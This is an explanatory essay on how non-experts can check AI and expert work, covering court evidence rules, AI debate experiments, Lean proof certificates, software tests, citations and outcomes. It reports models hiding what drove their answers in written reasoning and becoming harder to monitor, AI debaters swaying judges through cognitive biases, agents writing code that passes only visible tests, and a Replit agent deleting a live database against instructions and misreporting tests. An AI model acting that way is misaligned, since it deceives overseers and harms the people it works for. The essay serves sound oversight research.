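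Evidence on scientific training is encouraging but harder to interpret. In the CSAFE survey, judges with more extensive training in forensic evidence reported excluding a higher percentage of it. They may have become better at recognising bad evidence or more suspicious of all of it, and exclusion rates alone cannot distinguish the two. In Wiechert's experiments, people with doctorates did distinguish between stronger and weaker research. Their doctorates could be in any subject, so training in method seems to be useful outside the field where a person acquired it. However, people who finish doctorates may also differ from others in ways unrelated to training.

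### AI output without an expert

Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which now contains the American test for expert testimony, applies when an expert relies on AI. The expert has to defend that choice in court, which can go badly. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a 2026 trial in which the witness had used ChatGPT to help create his report. It is unclear whether the rule also applies when a party instead offers the AI's output through someone like a technician who only ran a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works.

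The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 to close the gap. The first version applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if those requirements would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. In May 2026 the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, set out a revised version. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives its full text, which replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". The party offering the output would have to show that it

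1. will help the judge or jury,
2. rests on enough facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. applies them reliably to the case at hand.

The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. A judge could accept other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". The drafters therefore did not want judges to assess the machine's output alone, and their proposal would make escalation to an expert routine.

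A draft note to the rule lists questions for the judge to consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown it to be reliable. But an expert could overcome this by describing how the system was trained and producing validation studies that show a low error rate.

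The 2025 version drew more than 70 written comments, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. The Justice Department believed Rule 702 already applied and the proposal addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed and said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

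The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that the rule's wording would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics worried that the rule would make it easier to offer AI evidence without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right that parties can already do this, but a rule that sets out how to get such evidence admitted might still prompt more of them to try.

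On 7 May 2026 the committee set the revised rule aside for further study instead of publishing it for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October, partly to help decide whether it needed a rule at all. By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that Ontario was moving ahead with its own rules and expected to have a text that month.

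Even under Rule 707, jurors could hear AI evidence with no expert to question. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors that machines make mistakes and tell them not to assume the output is reliable. If a general warning makes jurors sceptical of all AI evidence, they will discount sound evidence along with unsound. A warning about a particular weakness, such as poor accuracy on blurred photographs, would give them a way to tell the two apart.

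### Reading an AI's stated reasoning

Outside court, an overseer can put the Daubert questions to the company that sells an AI system or to whoever evaluated it. Asking the AI itself is less useful, because it can produce a plausible error rate that nobody has measured. A measured error rate still needs interpretation, as with the shoeprints. The overseer has to know which errors are included and whether the test cases resembled the ones at hand.

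Many AI systems also write out their reasoning, which an overseer can use in two ways. One is to check it as an argument. If each step of a calculation follows from the last, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. Overseers also read the reasoning as testimony about what led the model to its answer, and that testimony can be false. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in 2025 by slipping hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen a justification that left out what had changed the answer.

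Newer models may be harder to check this way. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. Reasoning with no visible mistakes is therefore weaker evidence of a sound process than it looks, but a visible mistake is still a good reason to reject or escalate the answer.

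Human experts also give reasons that aren't their real ones, but an overseer can rerun an AI with one detail changed. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan and lists the applicant's low income as the reason. The overseer can double the income, leave everything else alone and rerun the application several times. If the model's output is still a refusal based on low income, the explanation is wrong, and the overseer doesn't need to know anything about lending to find this out.

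## Rival experts and AI debate

An overseer who can't find the flaw in an argument can turn to someone who has a reason to look for it. In a trial, each side's experts gain by exposing the other side's mistakes, and the jurors only have to compare what they hear, which should take less knowledge than checking the work themselves. A juror who would not have thought of a confound may still notice that one expert has pointed one out and the other has not ruled it out.

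But a witness whose job is to disagree will dispute sound work as well as bad. Rival witnesses help only if jurors accept objections to real errors more often than objections to invented ones.

### Opposing experts in court

In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flawed research, a safeguard the Supreme Court had relied on in *Daubert*. They gave mock jurors a written trial transcript in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave a standard rebuttal, or an expert who addressed the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the rebuttal addressed its methods. The opposing expert made them more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but no better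 at telling sound research from flawed.

*Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reported the same general scepticism. In one of the dissertation's three studies, Levett tried to correct for jurors' attitudes and for the way they heard about experts' credentials, but the improvements needed more testing.

In *Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015), 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault trial in which an expert overstated what hair comparison can prove. Jurors gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defence expert explained the method's limits, while instructions from the judge had no effect. This looks more encouraging, but no group heard sound hair testimony, so the study can't show whether the defence expert taught jurors to recognise an overstatement or just made them doubt hair evidence. Levett and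 Kovera's jurors would also have seemed well taught if they had read only about flawed research.

*Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021), a much larger experiment with 1,716 adults, compared three rebuttals to a prosecution fingerprint expert. One defence expert explained the general risk of error in comparing fingerprints, one testified that this print was unsuitable for comparison, and one testified that it was not the defendant's. All three changed what jurors thought of the prosecution's evidence, but the two that offered a new conclusion about the print worked best. Jurors could not check those conclusions any more easily than the original one. Apart from the fingerprint evidence itself, the effect also depended on whether jurors worried more about convicting the innocent or acquitting the guilty.

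### When lying is expensive

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used maths problems, which have known answers, to measure the effects of rivalry between experts. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a problem from the SAT, the American college admission test. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank. Before each problem, two participants became experts, who saw the correct answer and then told the others "a" or "b", truthfully or not. One expert earned money for every listener who got the problem right, and the other for every listener who got it wrong. The listeners knew this, but not which expert was which.

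In other rounds, experts paid a fine for lying, or the experimenter checked their statements and replaced false ones with the correct answer before reading them out. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons and the listeners read the transcript. The table gives estimated earnings per problem, in cents. Hard problems are those that fewer than half of the unaided participants got right.

| | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | All listeners, hard problems |
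|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 2 |
| Rival experts | 7 | 19 | 13 |
| Rivals, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| Rivals, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| Rivals, every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 38 |
| Rivals, 50% chance of a check | 32 | 29 | −9 |
| Rivals exchange reasons | 27 | 34 | 12 |

A listener who answers every problem and earns 7 cents on average is right 57% of the time, and one who earns 35 cents is right 85% of the time.

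Rivalry alone did not help the less skilled listeners. If one expert says "a" and the other says "b", a listener who cannot solve the problem cannot tell who is right. Fines for lying did help. With eleven listeners, which was typical, the hostile expert could gain at most $5.50 by misleading them, so a $15 fine made lying unprofitable and gave both experts reason to give the same answer. Listeners could notice that two people with opposite interests agreed without doing any mathematics. Boudreau and McCubbins had not expected the $1 fine to work nearly as well, since a successful liar could still profit.

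The less skilled were only the lower half of this group, and some had outscored 87% of test takers nationally. The fines and checks also required someone who knew the answer. An organisation could have experts check a sample of AI outputs, but partial checking had mixed results. A 50% chance of a check helped the less skilled overall, but listeners lost money on the hard problems.

Having experts exchange reasons doesn't require an answer key. It raised less skilled listeners' earnings from 7 cents to 27, but on hard problems listeners earned about the same as when the experts gave answers without reasons. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the arguments were too difficult to follow or turned into accusations of lying.

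### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that AI systems could oversee each other in a similar way. In their scheme, called debate:

1. Two AI systems, usually copies of the same model, receive a question and take opposite answers.
2. They make short statements over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has said.
3. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks a winner.
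4. In training, the winner receives a reward at the loser's expense, so the models learn whatever wins debates.

Lying therefore hurts a debater only if it makes the debater lose. The proposal's premise is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, training should favour honest arguments.

Debate can also reduce how much of a problem the judge has to examine. Suppose one AI states the total of 1,024 numbers and the other disputes it. The first AI must then give a subtotal for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two subtotals add up to the claimed total. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong. The second AI picks that half, and they repeat the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge has done ten additions instead of more than a thousand.

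This works because the second AI can always find the half with the mistake. But a dishonest debater might build a long argument with a mistake that its opponent can't locate or can't explain to the judge. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a modified form of debate meant to reduce it.

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and the judge can often ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge.

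### The hidden text

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debate with people on difficult reading-comprehension questions. They reported in 2022 that neither one round of arguments nor two helped people answer the questions.

Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 by letting debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many of their mistakes in consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues then used AI debaters and science-fiction stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Judges who could not see the story again did better with debate than with a consultant or with no help, and human judges did better than AI judges.

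Hiding the story from the judge is an imperfect substitute for a lack of expertise. A judge who lacks a fact can get it from a debater who quotes the right passage, but a layperson with a medical study often has every word in front of them and can't tell what the words imply. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence.

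Experiments with weaker AI models as judges support this reading. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues compared debate with having the judge answer directly. Debate was better when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed in mathematics, coding and logic, where the debaters had no extra text.

### Debate about unfamiliar science

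In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose subjects that most people know little about instead of using a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics such as mirror-image molecules, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and gave up.

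The study analysed judgements from 507 people in five experiments. Each person chose a statement, rated their confidence, went through a debate or a consultancy, and then chose again. The debaters and consultants were all Claude Opus 4.5. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants agreed not to look anything up.

About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Such beliefs were common enough among the recruits, and where one group was too large, the researchers randomly removed some of its members. The main comparison included 172 people.

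| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |

The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the judges' final accuracy of 57.6% is modest for a choice between two statements. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes chance. The judges also began below chance, so guessing at random after the debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. Those who started with a false general belief were still wrong more than half the time after the debate.

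The individual changes of mind are more encouraging. Debate moved 19 judges from the wrong statement to the right one and only four the other way, a split that is unlikely to arise by chance. Consultancy corrected 16 judges and misled 18, and it raised judges' confidence more than debate did. Talking to one persuasive AI may therefore make a person more confident without making them better informed.

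People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether their judgements were correct. In a larger pool that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% of all judgements were correct, compared with 75% of those with a confidence rating of at least 85. Only about 28% of judgements had a rating that high. An organisation could accept those and escalate the rest, but a quarter of the judgements it accepted would still be wrong.

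Carro and colleagues also formed 72 groups of three after the fact by combining the individual answers of judges who had seen the same debate. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after, the best overall result of any method the study tried with human judges.

Weighting votes by confidence raised the number of groups that were right only from 45 to 47. In the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after debate, so most of the improvement seems to come from the debate and a smaller part from voting. How much voting helps depends on how independent the judges' errors are. Discussion did not help, since groups that actually discussed the debate were 63% accurate before the discussion and 62% accurate after it.

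The questions were much simpler than typical expert work. They depended on facts rather than long chains of reasoning, and no domain experts checked the statements.

### Prior beliefs and cognitive biases

Overseers often have opinions about the subject before they see any argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The advisers were all GPT-4o, with references to cite, and the judges could question them between rounds.

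Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, whose accuracy rose by about seven points with debate and fell by about seven with consultancy. A consultant talked them out of a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, and debate's advantage among them was too small to distinguish from chance.

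Mostly correct beliefs about a subject thus did not protect people from being misled by a single adviser. Someone who believes that masks work can still be wrong about which masks work better, and may be easy to mislead on that point.

Debaters can also win by exploiting people's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AI systems. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to appeal to one of four biases. The rewritten side accused the true culprit in some debates and the wrong person in others.

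On average, the manipulation moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. None of the four biases had a statistically significant effect alone. The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation had swayed at least one AI judge, so arguments selected less carefully might have a smaller effect. However, training a model over many debates to win votes would similarly select for arguments that sway judges.

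Judges who said they had judged debates before, or that they knew detective stories well, were no more accurate than the others. Familiarity with the particular bias made no difference to how often judges sided with the debater who exploited it. Judges reported noticing biased behaviour in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others, so they could barely detect it. The 30% who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

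Even without manipulation, these judges were right only about half the time. They did much better when the truthful side spoke first, but it always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in Carro's experiments, so an organisation would have to test whether confidence predicts accuracy on its own tasks before using it to decide what to escalate.

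### When the AI is usually right

In all the human comparisons above, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair, because one of the two debaters is always wrong, but few people would consult an AI that was right only half the time. An AI that was right 90% of the time, and argued for the answer it judged correct, would be a much better consultant.

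Rahman's data permit a rough estimate of how much better. Judges ended up with the correct answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right with probability p, and judges behave the same way, then

judge accuracy = 0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

At p = 0.5 this gives about 60%, as in the experiment. It exceeds debate's 70% once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time. A more reliable AI does not improve debate's result, because one debater still has to defend the wrong answer.

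The table below applies the same figures to 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong. The debate column assumes that judges don't know which answer the AI would have given by itself, and that they are equally accurate whether that answer is right or wrong.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 100 | 37 | 70 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 900 | 145 | 269 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 21% | 21% |
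| Accuracy if the judge's verdict is final | 79% | 70% |

Debate and consultancy both fall short of the 90% deference baseline. If the judge makes the final decision, debate does more harm than consultancy because it leads the judge to overrule more correct answers.

Debate looks better when an expert reviews whatever the judge rejects. It then finds nearly twice as many errors as consultancy, where the judge hears from a single consultant, and takes about the same amount of expert time per error found. Debate also makes judges better at telling errors from correct answers, since the gap between their catch rate and false-alarm rate is 40 points instead of 21. But the consultant in this comparison is wrong half the time, which makes the difference easier to see and greatly understates how accurate a person would be with a good AI and no debate.

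Real judges would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right, which would lower both rates. In *Confirmation bias*, where people did know this, seeing arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

One alternative is to let the AI choose its side. Fabien Roger's 2024 post *Open consultancy* argues that this can work even with an AI that may be trying to deceive people, if developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Elasky and colleagues adopted this version because forcing a consultant to defend answers it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak. In their debates, one model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second was also free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

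Debate beat this stronger form of consultancy for three of the five model combinations tested. In those three, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about as many correct solutions as with consultancy. A single critique produced almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the two combinations where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five combinations, and the judges were all AI models. But people who cannot follow either side can do little but treat arguments as testimony, as Levett and Kovera's jurors seem to have done. A critic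 can free them from relying on testimony by pointing to something they can check, such as an input that makes a program give the wrong answer.

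## Tests, sources and formal proofs

An overseer who runs a program and gets a wrong answer can reject it without following anyone's argument about the code. Overseers can also check other kinds of work without such an argument, for example by looking up a source or waiting to see what happens. The table ranks five checks by how much they leave for an expert to do, starting with the least.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What still takes expertise |
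|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement is true | Confirming that the statement and its definitions mean what they should |
| Executable test | The work gives the right result on the inputs tried | Choosing inputs that would expose an error |
| Cited source | Somebody published the claim | Judging the source and noticing what the AI left out |
| Observed outcome | Things went well this time | Separating the AI's effect from luck and other causes |
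| Plausible look | Very little | Nearly everything |

The order is rough. A car that won't start is an observed outcome, for example, and is easier to interpret than many software tests.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A prize offered for a proof in 1908 attracted 621 incorrect attempts in its first year, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Andrew Wiles presented a much better attempt in 1993, but expert reviewers took two months to find a serious gap in it, and Wiles took another year to repair it.

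Lean, a programming language for mathematics, replaces most of that reviewing. A proof's author writes out every step in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the rules of logic and from what came before. The check is the same whether the author is a professor, an amateur or an AI.

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Nobody has to understand the other lines to accept the result. A separate program confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, whose maintainers check such statements by hand.

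Specialists rely on Lean in the same way. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional shape with flat faces. Huiberts, who works in the field, had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Lean (2026) describes an earlier case in which Johan Commelin's team verified a proof by the mathematician Peter Scholze without fully understanding it.

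An overseer still has to check that the certificate is genuine. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean displaying tick marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The company had found a bug that let it "prove" that an empty piece of text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. But Lean can list the assumptions behind a proof, and this list contained one more than the standard three. A layperson could reject any proof with a fourth assumption without knowing what the assumptions are.

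Lean's kernel has had a bug too, so it helps to run a second checker that other people wrote, as Anthropic did. Even rerunning the check can be difficult. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried it on the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

Lean checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check whether that statement is the one people had in mind.

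Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Suppose an AI translates the conjecture into Lean but defines a prime as a positive whole number that is divisible by 1 and itself, leaving out "above 1" and "only". Every positive whole number now counts as prime, so the proof is easy, because any even number n is the sum of 1 and n − 1. Lean will correctly accept the proof, and the theorem will still read "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes".

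A non-expert might catch a wrong definition by trying it on familiar cases. For example, a definition of "prime" that includes 9 is wrong. This works for primes because most people learned about them at school, but few could name a test case for the definitions in modern mathematics.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example of an error that makes a statement impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version of Fermat's theorem that forgets to exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This kind of mistake is less dangerous than one that makes a statement easier to prove, because Lean will reject every attempt to prove the false statement.

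The classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to rule out errors in a proof. These groups are the building blocks of symmetry, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines, which AI agents directed by the company's staff had written in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the project also found a problem in a published argument and had to work around it.

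Somebody would have to read roughly 5,600 lines of definitions to confirm that the Lean statement is correct. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is correct. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition loose enough to cover extra groups could still go undetected.

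OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, a little under half of them with Lean code, and in around 38 cases, according to Xena, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks for a Lean expert to confirm the statement of any theorem that Mathlib doesn't already contain.

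A certificate also doesn't show that the explanation written for human readers is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof was wrong.

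Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American wrote that Lean certification "all but guarantees" that proof's correctness, which is fair if "correctness" refers to the theorem. They agree that the theorem is certified and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. The mismatches matter to an engineer who borrows an estimate from the middle of the paper, but not to an overseer who needs to know only whether the theorem is true.

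### Answers that anyone can try

Some mathematical results don't need Lean. The Jacobian conjecture concerned functions made of polynomials. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant, which measures how a function stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function never sends two different points to the same place. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample on X that he had found with Anthropic's Fable model. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces it. The function turns a point (x, y, z) into three new numbers:

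(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone with a calculator can check that the function sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). Confirming that the determinant is always −2 takes some calculus or a computer algebra program. Neither check requires knowing how Fable found the function, but the overseer needs someone to explain that these are the two facts to check and that together they refute the conjecture.

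Nobody could check the polynomial Hirsch result by building one of the shapes in OpenAI's construction and counting its edges. According to an AI that Huiberts asked, the smallest shape has so many dimensions that the number is ten billion billion digits long.

### Why passing tests mislead people

Software is easier to try out than most expert work because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) tested how well this works by giving 36 people with at least basic Python knowledge six short programming tasks and an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and contained a silent defect that the checks did not detect in the other two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

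Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished program 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up what each club member owed. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The made-up amounts below show what different tests would reveal.

| Test | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
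| A $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

Only the last test distinguishes the two programs. A thousand tests without a refund would all pass, and each might make the overseer slightly more confident. Nine of the 12 people whose program had this defect fixed it, perhaps because everyone knows how refunds work. Only one in 12 fixed a timetable program that treated back-to-back classes as overlapping. To find that defect, someone had to think of testing a class that starts the minute another ends.

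Participants did something beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One participant said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Participants obtained evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 cases, and they recognised the problem in 30 of those. They had much more trouble choosing a test that could reveal the defect than interpreting its result, although people who think of the right test may also be better at interpreting it.

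Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Participants improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier programs had done, but their confidence hardly changed. They didn't run extra checks any more often, though they seem to have chosen better ones.

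Professionals also rely on tests. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated test results as guarantees that the code was correct. The paper also cites research on AI-written repairs that pass the tests but don't work. An agent that can see the tests can write code that satisfies those tests and nothing else, so an organisation should hide some tests from it. Having the agent write the tests is also risky, because an agent that has misunderstood refunds, for example, may make the same mistake in both the program and the test.

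### People who cannot program

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could read code. Most evidence about people who can't comes from projects that went wrong publicly, like Moltbook, so it doesn't show how often their projects go well.

A 2025 security survey gives a better idea of how common such flaws are. Matt Palmer, who worked at Replit, examined 1,645 apps made with a competing product, Lovable, which builds websites from plain-English instructions. Semafor reported that 170 of them, about one in ten, let outsiders access users' information. As at Moltbook, the cause was missing or inadequate rules about who may read the database.

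Lovable had a security scan, but by Palmer's account it checked only whether such rules existed, not whether they worked. An owner who saw a clean scan had the same problem as the participants whose checks all passed. A real test would be simple to read, because someone would open a particular web address without logging in and see whether other people's records appeared. But a person who has never built a database wouldn't know there is an address to try.

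In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of a project belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin also complained that it had invented data and misreported test results. A non-programmer can guard against false test reports by having a separate system run the tests and display the results, but this won't reveal problems that the tests don't cover.

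### What a citation establishes

Many claims can't be tested by running them, as a program can, but an AI can give a source for them. The easiest check is whether the source exists, which takes a web search and no expertise. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues had caught an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said the experience "snapped me out of it" and prompted more careful checking.

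Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work than checking that the source exists. In 2025 Kevin Wu and colleagues examined medical answers that several models gave with references. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were not supported by the sources it cited. Current models may do better, but the check is still worthwhile, and a careful layperson can often do it when the claim is a plain fact or number. It is harder when the AI has paraphrased the source. If a drug reduces the risk of a stroke from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, "the drug halves the risk" and "the drug helps one patient in 1,000" are both accurate. A reader who finds the first phrase in the paper will conclude that the claim is supported, but may still overestimate the benefit.

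An accurate citation can also cite a bad study. The mock jurors described earlier rarely noticed confounds in research they were shown, and there is little reason to expect better from someone who clicks a link to confirm a sentence.

Omissions are worse, because checking the citations provided won't reveal them. Suppose 40 trials have tested a useless drug. By the usual statistical standard, about one will show a benefit by chance. If an AI cites only that trial, the trial is real and supports the claim, and its methods may be excellent. To spot the problem, the overseer would have to know about the other 39. Asking for a systematic review, which gathers all the trials on a question, usually solves this, but the overseer has to know that such reviews exist and that this question calls for one.

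### Waiting to see what happens

Outcomes work best as a check when they come quickly and often and leave little room for interpretation. A shopkeeper who uses an AI to predict weekly bread sales can compare the forecast with actual sales every Saturday, and within a few months will know how accurate the forecasts are.

Much expert work can't be tested soon after it is done. Someone who takes an AI's advice on a pension may not learn for 30 years whether it was sound. By then the AI's developer will have replaced the model many times, so the result will come too late to help anyone oversee that model.

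Rare errors are also hard to learn about from outcomes. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake once in 1,000 cases, an overseer who has watched it handle 200 has about an 82% chance of having seen no disaster. The overseer would have to watch about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

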